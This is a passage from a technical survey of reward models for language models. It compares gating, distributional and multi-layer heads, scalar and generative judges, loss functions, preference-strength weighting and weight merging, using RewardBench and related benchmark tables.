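The other part, a gating network with three hidden layers, receives only the internal state at the end of the prompt. Its output is a set of 19 weights gᵢ(x), none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) × rᵢ′

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the gating network gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness a weight of 0.3. A refusal rated 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness scores 0.69, while a compliant answer rated 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness scores 0.34. With the weights reversed, the compliant answer would score 0.66 and the refusal 0.41.

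Wang and colleagues trained the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million preference pairs, again without changing the backbone. Their RewardBench results, as four-category means, are:

| Model | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

This is the best evidence that a head can matter a great deal, since the score rose by 6.1 points while the backbone stayed the same. For any one prompt the gating weights are constant, so R is a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x, y), as in FsfairX. The difference is that ArmoRM computes new weights for each prompt, while FsfairX uses the same weights for all of them. The internal state of FsfairX must therefore already have contained the information needed to rank many of the pairs it got wrong.

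The new head came with new training data, though. The rating datasets hold about 585,000 examples, including 50,000 on code, and the pairs used to train the gating network include 80,000 from step-by-step mathematical solutions. The score on Reasoning, which tests code and mathematics, rose by 10.9 points. Wang and colleagues do not report training an ordinary head on the same data. Park and colleagues raised the score of FsfairX by 4.7 points with the OffsetBias pairs and some weight merging, so a large gain is possible without a gating network.

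### Heads that predict a distribution

People often disagree about how good an answer is, and a single number cannot express that. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a head that predicts a normal distribution for each of the five HelpSteer2 ratings. For rating i, the head outputs a mean μᵢ and the logarithm σᵢ of a standard deviation. They trained this model, URM, in two ways. Maximum likelihood makes the actual ratings Rᵢ as probable as possible under the predicted distributions:

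L = −Σ log P(Rᵢ)

The alternative draws a random rating from each distribution and penalises its squared error:

L = Σ (μᵢ + α exp(σᵢ) − Rᵢ)²

where α is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over α, each term equals (μᵢ − Rᵢ)² + exp(2σᵢ). The second part gets smaller as the predicted spread does, so this loss pushes the spread towards zero whether or not people disagree. It mostly adds noise during training. Lou and colleagues likewise found that maximum likelihood gives better estimates of uncertainty, although the sampling version scores higher on RewardBench.

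QRM replaces the normal distribution with quantiles, which can describe a distribution of any shape. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, kept the frozen FsfairX backbone, the 19 attributes and the gating approach of ArmoRM. For each attribute he fitted 19 linear outputs, which predict the 5% quantile, the 10% quantile and so on up to 95%. The loss for quantile τ, with a prediction q and an actual rating y, is

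L = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

With τ at 0.9, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore the value that about 90% of ratings fall below. The gating network then averages the quantiles across attributes, and the score is the mean of the result.

QRM reached 91.2 on RewardBench, 0.4 points above ArmoRM. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting ratings better. But the quantiles are all linear functions of f(x, y), so their mean is too, and the final score has the same form as ArmoRM's. The two models differ only in how their weights were fitted. Besides using quantile regression, Dorka capped the data at 60,000 examples per attribute and penalised large weights. Any of these changes, or chance, could account for the 0.4 points.

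LDL-Reward takes its name from label distribution learning, in which a model predicts a share for every possible label. It might give 10% to a rating of 2, 30% to 3 and 60% to 4, for an average of 3.5.

Benchmark accuracy does not measure the spread that these heads predict. If the qualities of two answers follow independent normal distributions, the answer with the higher mean is more likely to be better, however wide the distributions are. Predicting a distribution can therefore raise accuracy only if it leads to better means. The ordinary loss already allows for noisy preferences, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a model that predicts distributions. The spread has other uses, such as helping developers discard doubtful scores, since Lou and colleagues found that URM's scores are more accurate when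 its uncertainty is low.

### Separating the head from its data

The best test of how much the head itself contributes is in the URM paper. Lou and colleagues started from two finished reward models, FsfairX and the first Skywork model with a Llama-3.1-8B backbone, and trained each of them further on HelpSteer2 with different heads. The RewardBench scores are:

| Head | Starting from FsfairX | Starting from Skywork |
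|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary head with one output per rating | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Distribution head, sampling | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Distribution head, maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

With FsfairX, the ordinary rating head adds 3.9 points and predicting distributions adds another 1.6, for a total gain of 5.5. Skywork 80K already contains pairs from HelpSteer2. With the Skywork model, the ordinary head lowers the score by half a point, and the best distribution head raises it by only 0.4 points over the original model.

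This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that most of the gain over FsfairX came from the HelpSteer2 data, because the 3.9 points also include the effect of switching from a single score to five ratings. Separating the two effects would require training FsfairX further on HelpSteer2 preference pairs with its original head.

Comparing finished models that share a backbone gives a similar picture. The table uses scores on the original RewardBench:

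| Backbone | Plain Skywork v0.2 | URM | QRM | LDL-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | – | 94.4 | 95.0 |

URM started from a trained Skywork model, and its gating network was then trained for about twelve more passes over Skywork 80K. Even so, URM scores slightly below the plain model trained on the decontaminated v0.2 data. The published QRM method also starts from a finished reward model. If the newer versions in the table do the same, their scores show that a new head adds almost nothing to a model that is already good.

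LDL-Reward has the largest lead, at 0.7 points, which amounts to about 13 pairs in Chat Hard. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the label distributions or additional training produced the lead.

### Deeper heads in image-and-text models

A head can also have more layers. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. They trained the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with each of seven heads, using about 200,000 preference pairs by default. SiLU and Tanh are activation functions, which let a network with several layers compute more than a weighted sum.

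| Layers in the head | Activation | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a two-layer head with SiLU works best, scoring 5.3 points higher than the linear head on VL-RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B also has a two-layer head.

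The results are too erratic to support a firm conclusion. Two linear layers with no activation function between them can compute only what one can, yet adding the second layer raised the MM-RLHF-RewardBench score by 2.9 points. Adding a third layer with SiLU then lowered the VL-RewardBench score by 5.1 points, and adding a fifth recovered 4.4 of the points lost by then. Another experiment in the same paper includes a scalar model, described as having a linear head, that averages 75.6 over the three VL-RewardBench categories. In the comparison of heads, however, the linear version averages 70.3 and the best two-layer version 75.6. Either the model in the other experiment actually had the two-layer head, or two runs of the same design differed by as much as the supposed effect of the head.

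Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on text-only reward models with several runs per head. A second layer is easy to try, but its benefit remains uncertain without that evidence.

### How generative reward models reach a verdict

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token. It usually takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B". Training can be as simple as raising the probability of the right letter. Many recent models write out their reasoning first, so they can solve a mathematics problem or check a program before comparing the answers. A scalar model has to do all of this in a single pass through the backbone.

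In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models in two stages. First, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained why the chosen answer was better in each of about 8,700 preference pairs, and RM-R1 learned to imitate these explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. RM-R1 first classifies the question. If the question calls for reasoning, the model solves it before evaluating the answers. Otherwise, it writes a list of weighted criteria and judges both answers by them.

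Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judge J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs, with no human labels. In 17,000 of them, the rejected answer responds to a distorted version of the prompt. In the other 5,000, it reaches the wrong result on a mathematics problem. Judges that compare two answers sometimes change their verdict when the order is swapped, so training gave J1 an extra reward only if its verdict was right in both orders. A scalar model does not have this problem because it scores each answer separately.

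DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes principles for each question, criticises the answers against them and then scores each one. It can repeat this 32 times, and a second reward model helps select which judgements to count. LMUnit, from Contextual AI, breaks quality down into small tests in plain language, such as whether the answer gives the correct date, and scores the answer on each.

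### Scalar and generative models of similar size

The RewardBench and RM-Bench scores below come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the PPE Correctness scores come from Liu and colleagues. Published RM-Bench scores for the same model can differ by several points (INF-ORM's range from 70.9 to 75.4), so comparing models within one paper's list is safer.

| Size | Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
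|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Skywork v0.2, Llama | Scalar | 93.1 | 72.1 | 62.5 |
| 8B | J1-Llama-8B | Generative | 85.7 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| 27B | Skywork v0.2, Gemma | Scalar | 94.3 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| 27B | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 88.5 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| 32B | RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | – |
| 70B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 64.4 |
| 70B | J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 |

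Scalar models lead on RewardBench at every size, but generative models lead on RM-Bench. One reason may be a flaw that Wu and colleagues mention in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct answer often puts its result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the words "# Answer", so a reward model can pick the right one by its format. RM-Bench was designed to make such cues useless.

Generative models also do better relative to scalar models as both get larger. On PPE Correctness, J1 is 3.3 points behind the scalar model at 8 billion parameters but 8.5 points ahead at 70 billion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same tendency on other benchmarks. There, scalar models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Size may matter more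 for generative models because written reasoning helps only if the model reasons well enough to reach the right answer.

The 8.5-point lead of J1-Llama-70B over INF-ORM on PPE Correctness comes partly from its backbone. J1 started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release than INF-ORM's Llama 3.1. Whitehouse and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 65.7 without judge training, 1.3 points above INF-ORM. Training on the 22,000 synthetic pairs added the other 7.2 points.

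DeepSeek's own models suggest that writing out a judgement does not guarantee a better one. Whitehouse and colleagues list a scalar and a generative DeepSeek model, both with 27 billion parameters and 237,000 training pairs. The scalar model scores 66.7 on PPE Correctness, while the generative model scores 59.8, or 63.2 with 32 judgements per question.

Better data can also matter more than the choice between the two types. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama as a scalar model on 26 million curated pairs, and it beats J1-Llama-70B by about 10 points on both PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. Part of that lead may come from the large language models that helped label its training data.

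### The same backbone and the same pairs

In a fair test, a scalar and a generative model would share a backbone and training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists an early comparison of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a generative model chose the best of 16 answers, 93.4% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with about 91.0% for a scalar model built on the same backbone.

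*BaseReward* also compares a scalar model with a generative model that writes long reasoning, using the same backbone and preference data for both. The generative model scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench (76.8 against 70.0), but the scalar model scored higher on VL-RewardBench (75.6 against 71.4). The generative model's advantage was mostly in safety and bias (99.6 against 42.9) and coding (79.6 against 49.3), where Zhang and colleagues believe a scalar model could catch up with suitable training data. The generative model was also trained on example reasoning written by GPT-4o, so it learned from more than the shared pairs.

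Wu and colleagues compared fast and slow judgements in a single Qwen3-8B model trained on 20,000 pairs, mostly from Skywork data. In fast mode, the model's first token is its verdict, while in slow mode it reasons in writing before deciding.

| Mode and training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, supervised training only | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| Slow, reinforcement learning only | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
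| Slow, both stages | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

The full slow version is ahead everywhere, but it also had an extra stage of training. When each mode has one stage of training, the slow mode has no advantage on RewardBench and leads by 3.3 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench. This lead can be fragile. When the smaller Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning alone, its slow mode dropped to 55.1 on JudgeBench because it often failed to reach a verdict, while its fast mode scored 66.9.

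The fast mode is also not quite a scalar model, since it takes in both answers at once. The Qwen3-8B version in the newer Skywork series is a true scalar model on the same backbone. It scores 93.7 on RewardBench, 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench after training on 26 million pairs. The slow model comes within two points of it on RewardBench and JudgeBench and beats it by 5.6 on RM-Bench, with about 1,300 times fewer preference pairs. This is a strong argument for written judgements when good preference data are scarce. Qwen3 could already reason before this training, so it only had to learn from the 20,000 pairs how to apply that ability to judging.

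Reasoning slows the model down. The 8-billion-parameter version takes about 0.12 seconds to give a fast verdict and about 27 seconds, or 230 times as long, to give a slow one. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the fast verdict in 25.7% of cases but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 18.1%. Wu and colleagues therefore let the model reason only when its fast verdict is uncertain, which kept the average accuracy about the same and cut the number of generated tokens by 22.5%.

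### From verdicts to rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each answer, but a generative judge that compares answers does not directly provide one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of converting such comparisons into scores. They trained scalar and generative models on the same Llama backbones with the same 40,500 human-labelled comparisons. Only the generative models learned from the annotators' written explanations.

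The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. To use it for training a chatbot, developers commonly take the probability that it prefers a new answer to a reference answer. After a page of reasoning the verdict is usually settled, so this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 and says little about how much better one answer is. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare each new answer with a fixed set of other answers and used the number of wins as the reward. The table gives the resulting chatbots' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with reference answers:

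| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, number of wins | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Generative, number of wins with eight votes per comparison | 37.5 | 41.3 |

When used in the common way, the generative model is only 0.9 to 2.6 points better than the scalar one. Counting wins adds another 3.6 to 4.4 points, and voting adds about two more. The experiment has no control that counts wins using the scalar model's scores, so some of the gain could come from rewarding ranks instead of raw scores, regardless of the type of model.

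Accuracy as a judge is also an unreliable guide to which generative model works best in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter judges that reason first with ones that give only a verdict, using each to train a chatbot of the same size. With trained judges, the verdict-only judge's chatbot peaked at 961 Elo points, while the reasoning judge's chatbot peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a chatbot trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated 542. In a separate test with judges saved at different points in their training, the most accurate judge did not produce the best chatbot.

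## Loss functions, preference strength and model merging

Changing the loss function takes a few lines of code and needs no new data, backbone or head, so developers have tried many variants. Most barely change a reward model's RewardBench score. Recording how much better the chosen answer is and combining several trained models have both helped more.

### Eight losses on the same pairs

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on the first release of Skywork 80K with eight different losses. In the formulas below, c and r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, Δ is the gap c − r, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The developer sets the constants T, γ, m and t.

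| Loss | Formula | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log P | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| With temperature | log(1 + exp(−Δ/T)) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − P)^γ log P | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(P − 0.5, 0))^γ log P | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
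| Tempered log | (1 − P^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t negative | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + exp(−c)) + log(1 + exp(r)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The introduction to the Skywork paper states that the plain loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. That is too strong, because its lead over four of the seven alternatives is half a point or less. A fairer reading is that a more complicated loss is unnecessary for this dataset.

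The temperature version shows how little some of these differences mean. Dividing the gap by T only rescales the scores, so a model that doubles all its scores has the same loss at T = 2 as the original model had at T = 1. The same ranking of answers therefore minimises the loss at both temperatures, and only the course of training differs. Even so, the Chat score fell by 1.5 points, or about five pairs.

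The focal losses and the tempered log differ from the plain loss in how much they emphasise pairs that the model gets wrong. If two pairs have a gap of 1.5, one in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, the plain loss is about 8 times as large for the wrong pair. Focal loss with γ at 2 raises that ratio to about 170, while the tempered log with t at −1 lowers it to about 3. The tempered log also caps the loss (at 0.5 in this example), so a pair with swapped labels cannot dominate training.

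The scores fit this difference. Focal loss has the best Chat Hard score of the eight, and the tempered log has the best Chat score but loses four points on Chat Hard. A model trained with a loss that gives little weight to badly misjudged pairs probably misses much of what it could learn from the adversarial OffsetBias pairs. The penalised version of focal loss, which comes from InternLM2, gives full weight to every wrongly ordered pair and reduces the weight only once P exceeds 0.5.

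Hinge loss stops correcting a pair once the gap between its chosen and rejected scores reaches the margin m. Margin squared error penalises any distance from m, so it also shrinks larger gaps, even though the model already ranks those pairs correctly. With m at 1, a correct gap of 5 has a loss of 16, the same as a wrong gap of −3.

Cross-entropy is the only loss function that clearly fails. It treats each answer separately, pushing the scores of chosen answers above zero and those of rejected answers below. But a rejected answer is only worse than the one it was paired with, and the Magpie selection favoured pairs in which both answers were good, so cross-entropy trains the model to give many good answers low scores. Chat accounts for 5.2 of the 6.2 points lost. On Safety, where a refusal or a compliant answer is often right or wrong for the prompt, cross-entropy scores highest.

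### Regularising the internal state

Training on preference pairs changes the backbone's internal state and may erase some of the general ability acquired in pretraining. GRM, a reward model that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a second term to the loss to prevent this. It keeps the next-token prediction layer alongside the scoring head, so the model continues to learn to write text while it learns to score, using the same internal state for both. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as better generalisation and a lower risk of over-optimisation, in which a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

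Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *MetaMetrics*, list GRM-Llama3-8B at 91.5 on RewardBench. Two other 8B models with a Llama 3 backbone score lower, ArmoRM at 90.4 and the Llama 3 version of URM at 89.9. GRM's lead can't be attributed to its extra loss term alone, because Liu and colleagues count GRM among the projects that adopted their data. The plain Skywork model with a Llama 3.1 backbone scores 92.5 without that term.

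### Ratings and comparisons for the same answers

None of the eight losses uses the size of a preference, but regression on human ratings does, since an answer rated 4 is further from one rated 1 than from one rated 3. Nobody could fairly test which approach was better until October 2024, when HelpSteer2-Preference became the first public dataset with both ratings and direct comparisons for the same answers. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues had tried turning ratings into pairs, but the pairs worked poorly for Bradley-Terry training.

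Their annotators therefore compared the two answers directly, judging one to be slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could mark both answers as invalid but could not choose a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three verdicts that agreed best, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by the same weighted kappa as for the HelpSteer2 ratings, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

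They tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, d, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, requires a larger gap for a stronger preference:

L = log(1 + exp(d − (c − r)))

The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which is their own proposal, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

L = d × log(1 + exp(r − c))

If a much better answer (d = 3) already scores 1.5 above the rejected one, the plain loss is 0.20 and the scaled loss is 0.60. The margin loss is 1.70, because the gap falls 1.5 short of the required 3. That is as high as the plain loss for a pair in the wrong order by 1.5. For such a pair, the margin loss is 4.51 and the scaled loss is 5.10. Scaling thus penalizes wrong orderings relatively more than the margin does. It has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

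All the models below are based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The second group of Bradley-Terry runs started from the regression model already trained on the helpfulness ratings.

| Training | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
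| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Regression, then scaled, extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the scaled Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two methods matters little if each uses all the information in its labels. The plain Bradley-Terry loss discards preference strength and ends up 1.2 points behind the scaled version. The datasets do not match perfectly, because regression can learn from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better, while the comparison data omit those pairs.

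Wang and colleagues got a further gain by using both methods in sequence. Regression training gave a score of 93.0, and Bradley-Terry training on the new comparisons then raised it to 93.7. When the second stage instead used the old ratings converted into pairs, the score was 92.9, so the improvement came from the new labels and not merely from more training. Reversing the order of the stages gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry scores can lie far outside the 0-to-4 range of the ratings and cause huge errors when regression starts.

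The last step, called ExPO, involves no training. It takes the change in the parameters between the regression model and the final one and extends it in the same direction:

θ = θ₀ + k(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the parameters of the regression model, θ₁ those of the model after the second stage, and k is 1.52, which Wang and colleagues chose after trying 29 settings. The resulting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, led RewardBench at the start of October 2024 with a score of 94.1.

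These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues compared three learning rates for each training method, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. This should raise all the rows about equally, so it affects comparisons between them less than the absolute scores.

Label quality mattered about as much as the loss. Putting back the 10% of pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, enough to cancel the gain from the scaled loss. Using all the annotations instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3.

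The annotators also wrote reasons for their choices, usually in about 100 words. A generative model trained to write such reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, and one trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0. Every scalar model in the table scored higher than both.

Nemotron is weaker on Chat Hard, where it scores 85.7 and the first Skywork model with a Gemma backbone scores 91.4. Wang and colleagues traced the gap to the source of the test labels. On the three parts of Chat Hard with human labels, the two models are within 2.2 points of each other. On the three parts that GPT-4 labelled, Skywork leads by 10.8 to 19.2 points. They suspect that Skywork learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data, which include the GPT-4-labelled OffsetBias pairs. OffsetBias also imitates how one of those three parts was built, so the shared labeller and the shared question design may both contribute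 to the gap.

### Taking INF-ORM apart

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which took first place in December 2024, combines the scaled loss with several other changes. Its developer, the company INF, started from the decontaminated v0.2 release of Skywork 80K and the same Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct backbone as Nemotron.

GPT-4o graded the preferred answer in every pair as slightly better, better or much better. The preference strengths therefore come from a language model, unlike those in HelpSteer2-Preference. The original Skywork pairs lack these grades, so INF-ORM learned from the same answers as the Skywork models but with more detailed labels.

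INF first gave the three grades weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the scaled loss, then switched to 1, 3 and 10. It reports that the second set worked better but doesn't give the scores. The table shows the loss for a pair with a gap of 1.5, first in the right order and then in the wrong one. It leaves out a factor α, which multiplies every pair's loss equally.

| Grade | Right order, weights 1, 2, 3 | Right order, weights 1, 3, 10 | Wrong order, weights 1, 2, 3 | Wrong order, weights 1, 3, 10 |
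|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Better | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 5.10 |
| Much better | 0.60 | 2.01 | 5.10 | 17.01 |

If the three grades were equally common and had equal gaps, "much better" pairs would account for half of the total loss under the first weighting and 71% under the second. "Slightly better" pairs would account for 17% and 7%.

The new weights also change which pairs influence the parameters most. As the first section explained, the plain loss corrects a pair with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.18 for a gap of 1.5 in the right order and 0.82 for the same gap in the wrong order. A weight of 10 raises the correction for a correctly ordered "much better" pair to 1.82, more than twice that for a wrongly ordered "slightly better" pair. This is nearly the reverse of focal loss, which concentrates on mistakes. The weighting makes sense if slight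 preferences are often mislabelled, as Wang and colleagues argue for human annotators, but it also gives a wrong "much better" label from GPT-4o ten times the weight of a wrong "slightly better" one.

INF also replaced the linear head with two layers:

score = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the internal state at the last token, a list of 8,192 numbers in this backbone, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix W₁ has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, so the head has about 67 million parameters instead of about 8,000. The larger head is still only 0.1% of the whole model.

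INF trained two models and merged them with a weight of 0.5 each. The plain Skywork model with a Gemma backbone is included for comparison.

| Model | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| INF-ORM, first run | 94.3 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| INF-ORM, second run | 94.4 | 95.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
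| INF-ORM, merged | 95.1 | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 |

Before INF merged its two runs, a backbone 2.6 times as large, grades from GPT-4o, a new loss and a larger head had together only matched the score of a 27-billion-parameter model with a linear head and the plain loss. INF-ORM took first place, by 0.8 points, only after the merge. The table lists 94.4 for the second run, but that run's category scores average 94.6, so merging may have added 0.5 points over the better run instead of 0.7.

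The other changes may still have helped. Llama 70B might suit the Skywork pairs less well than Gemma 27B, and the new loss or head could have made up for that. Wang and colleagues scored 1.2 points higher with the scaled loss than with the plain one on the same backbone, though they started from a lower score and used human grades. INF publishes no ablation of the backbone, the head or the weights. The most useful missing result is the score of a Llama-3.1-70B trained on Skywork v0.2 with a linear head and the plain loss. Merging two runs of the Gemma model would be just as informative, since merging is not specific to INF's recipe. It is also unclear whether a gap of 0.8 points exceeds chance.

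### Two ways to combine models

Score ensembling runs both models on every answer and averages their outputs:

score = ½ r₁(x, y) + ½ r₂(x, y)

Weight averaging combines the parameters once and then runs a single model:

θ = ½ θ₁ + ½ θ₂

This is the ExPO formula with k = 0.5, which gives the midpoint between two models instead of a point beyond the second. The two methods would give identical scores if the score were a linear function of all the parameters, but in a network with many layers it is not, so the results can differ.

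INF-ORM is almost certainly a weight average, although INF writes only that it "merged" the models and labels the result "averaged", which could also describe an ensemble. The published files contain 69.6 billion parameters, which matches one Llama 3.1 70B backbone without its next-token layer (about 69.5 billion) plus the two-layer head (0.07 billion). An ensemble would need twice as many. INF's example code also loads only one backbone and one head, and returns one score.

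### Why averaging parameters can work

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model can be merged by averaging their parameters. The merged model's accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two original models' accuracies, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Averaging works in this case because fine-tuning changes the models so little that they stay compatible. Two networks trained from scratch may solve a task in unrelated ways, so averaging their parameters may not produce a working model.

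Averaging only helps if the models differ somewhat, because identical models make identical errors. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the training data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They also started the runs from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run gave worse results because the checkpoints were either too similar or too early in training.

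The experiments used small PaLM models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. On 92,000 test pairs from unfamiliar language models, a model made by averaging two others was more accurate than either, but all the accuracies were between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The averaged model performed about as well as a score ensemble of the same two models, with half the compute.

The two methods differed more when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model memorised less than the ensemble, reproducing fewer of the wrong labels and doing slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs. It generalised better to the unfamiliar test pairs.

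Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. For a feature of the text to influence the score, the network has to detect it in one layer and use it in the next. Suppose a fraction p of runs learn a feature. An ensemble of many runs gives it a weight of p. Weight averaging multiplies both the detection and the use by p, so the feature's weight is p². A generally useful feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the averaged model. A quirk of a few mislabelled pairs that 20% of runs learn has weights of 0.2 and 0.04.

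The same reasoning applies to two runs, as in INF-ORM. A feature that both runs learned keeps its full weight under either method, while a feature that only one run learned keeps half its weight in an ensemble and a quarter in a weight average. If GPT-4o's grades or the Skywork labels contain errors that the two runs memorised differently, merging would remove much of the effect of those errors.

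INF-ORM's head fits this theory less well because its 67 million parameters have no pretrained values. If the two runs had started with different random heads, units in the same position would have been unrelated, and averaging would have garbled both heads. Since the merged model works, the runs probably shared a starting head, or the second run continued from the first. Ramé and colleagues avoid the problem by training a linear head on the frozen backbone before fine-tuning.

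Ramé and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a chatbot is trained against the reward model. A chatbot trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. The judge was the large PaLM model that had also labelled the training pairs. Averaging six reward models did better than averaging two, but averaging ten reached no higher peak than averaging six, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. They compared averaging with score ensembles using only two models at a time, because larger ensembles needed too many computing resources.

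### Merging with a language model

Weight averaging can also transfer knowledge from a model that was never trained on preference pairs. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model with language models that others had fine-tuned on mathematics. They gave the reward model a weight of 0.65 and the mathematics model 0.35, and kept the reward model's scoring head unchanged.

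| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardBench code | Chat Hard | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
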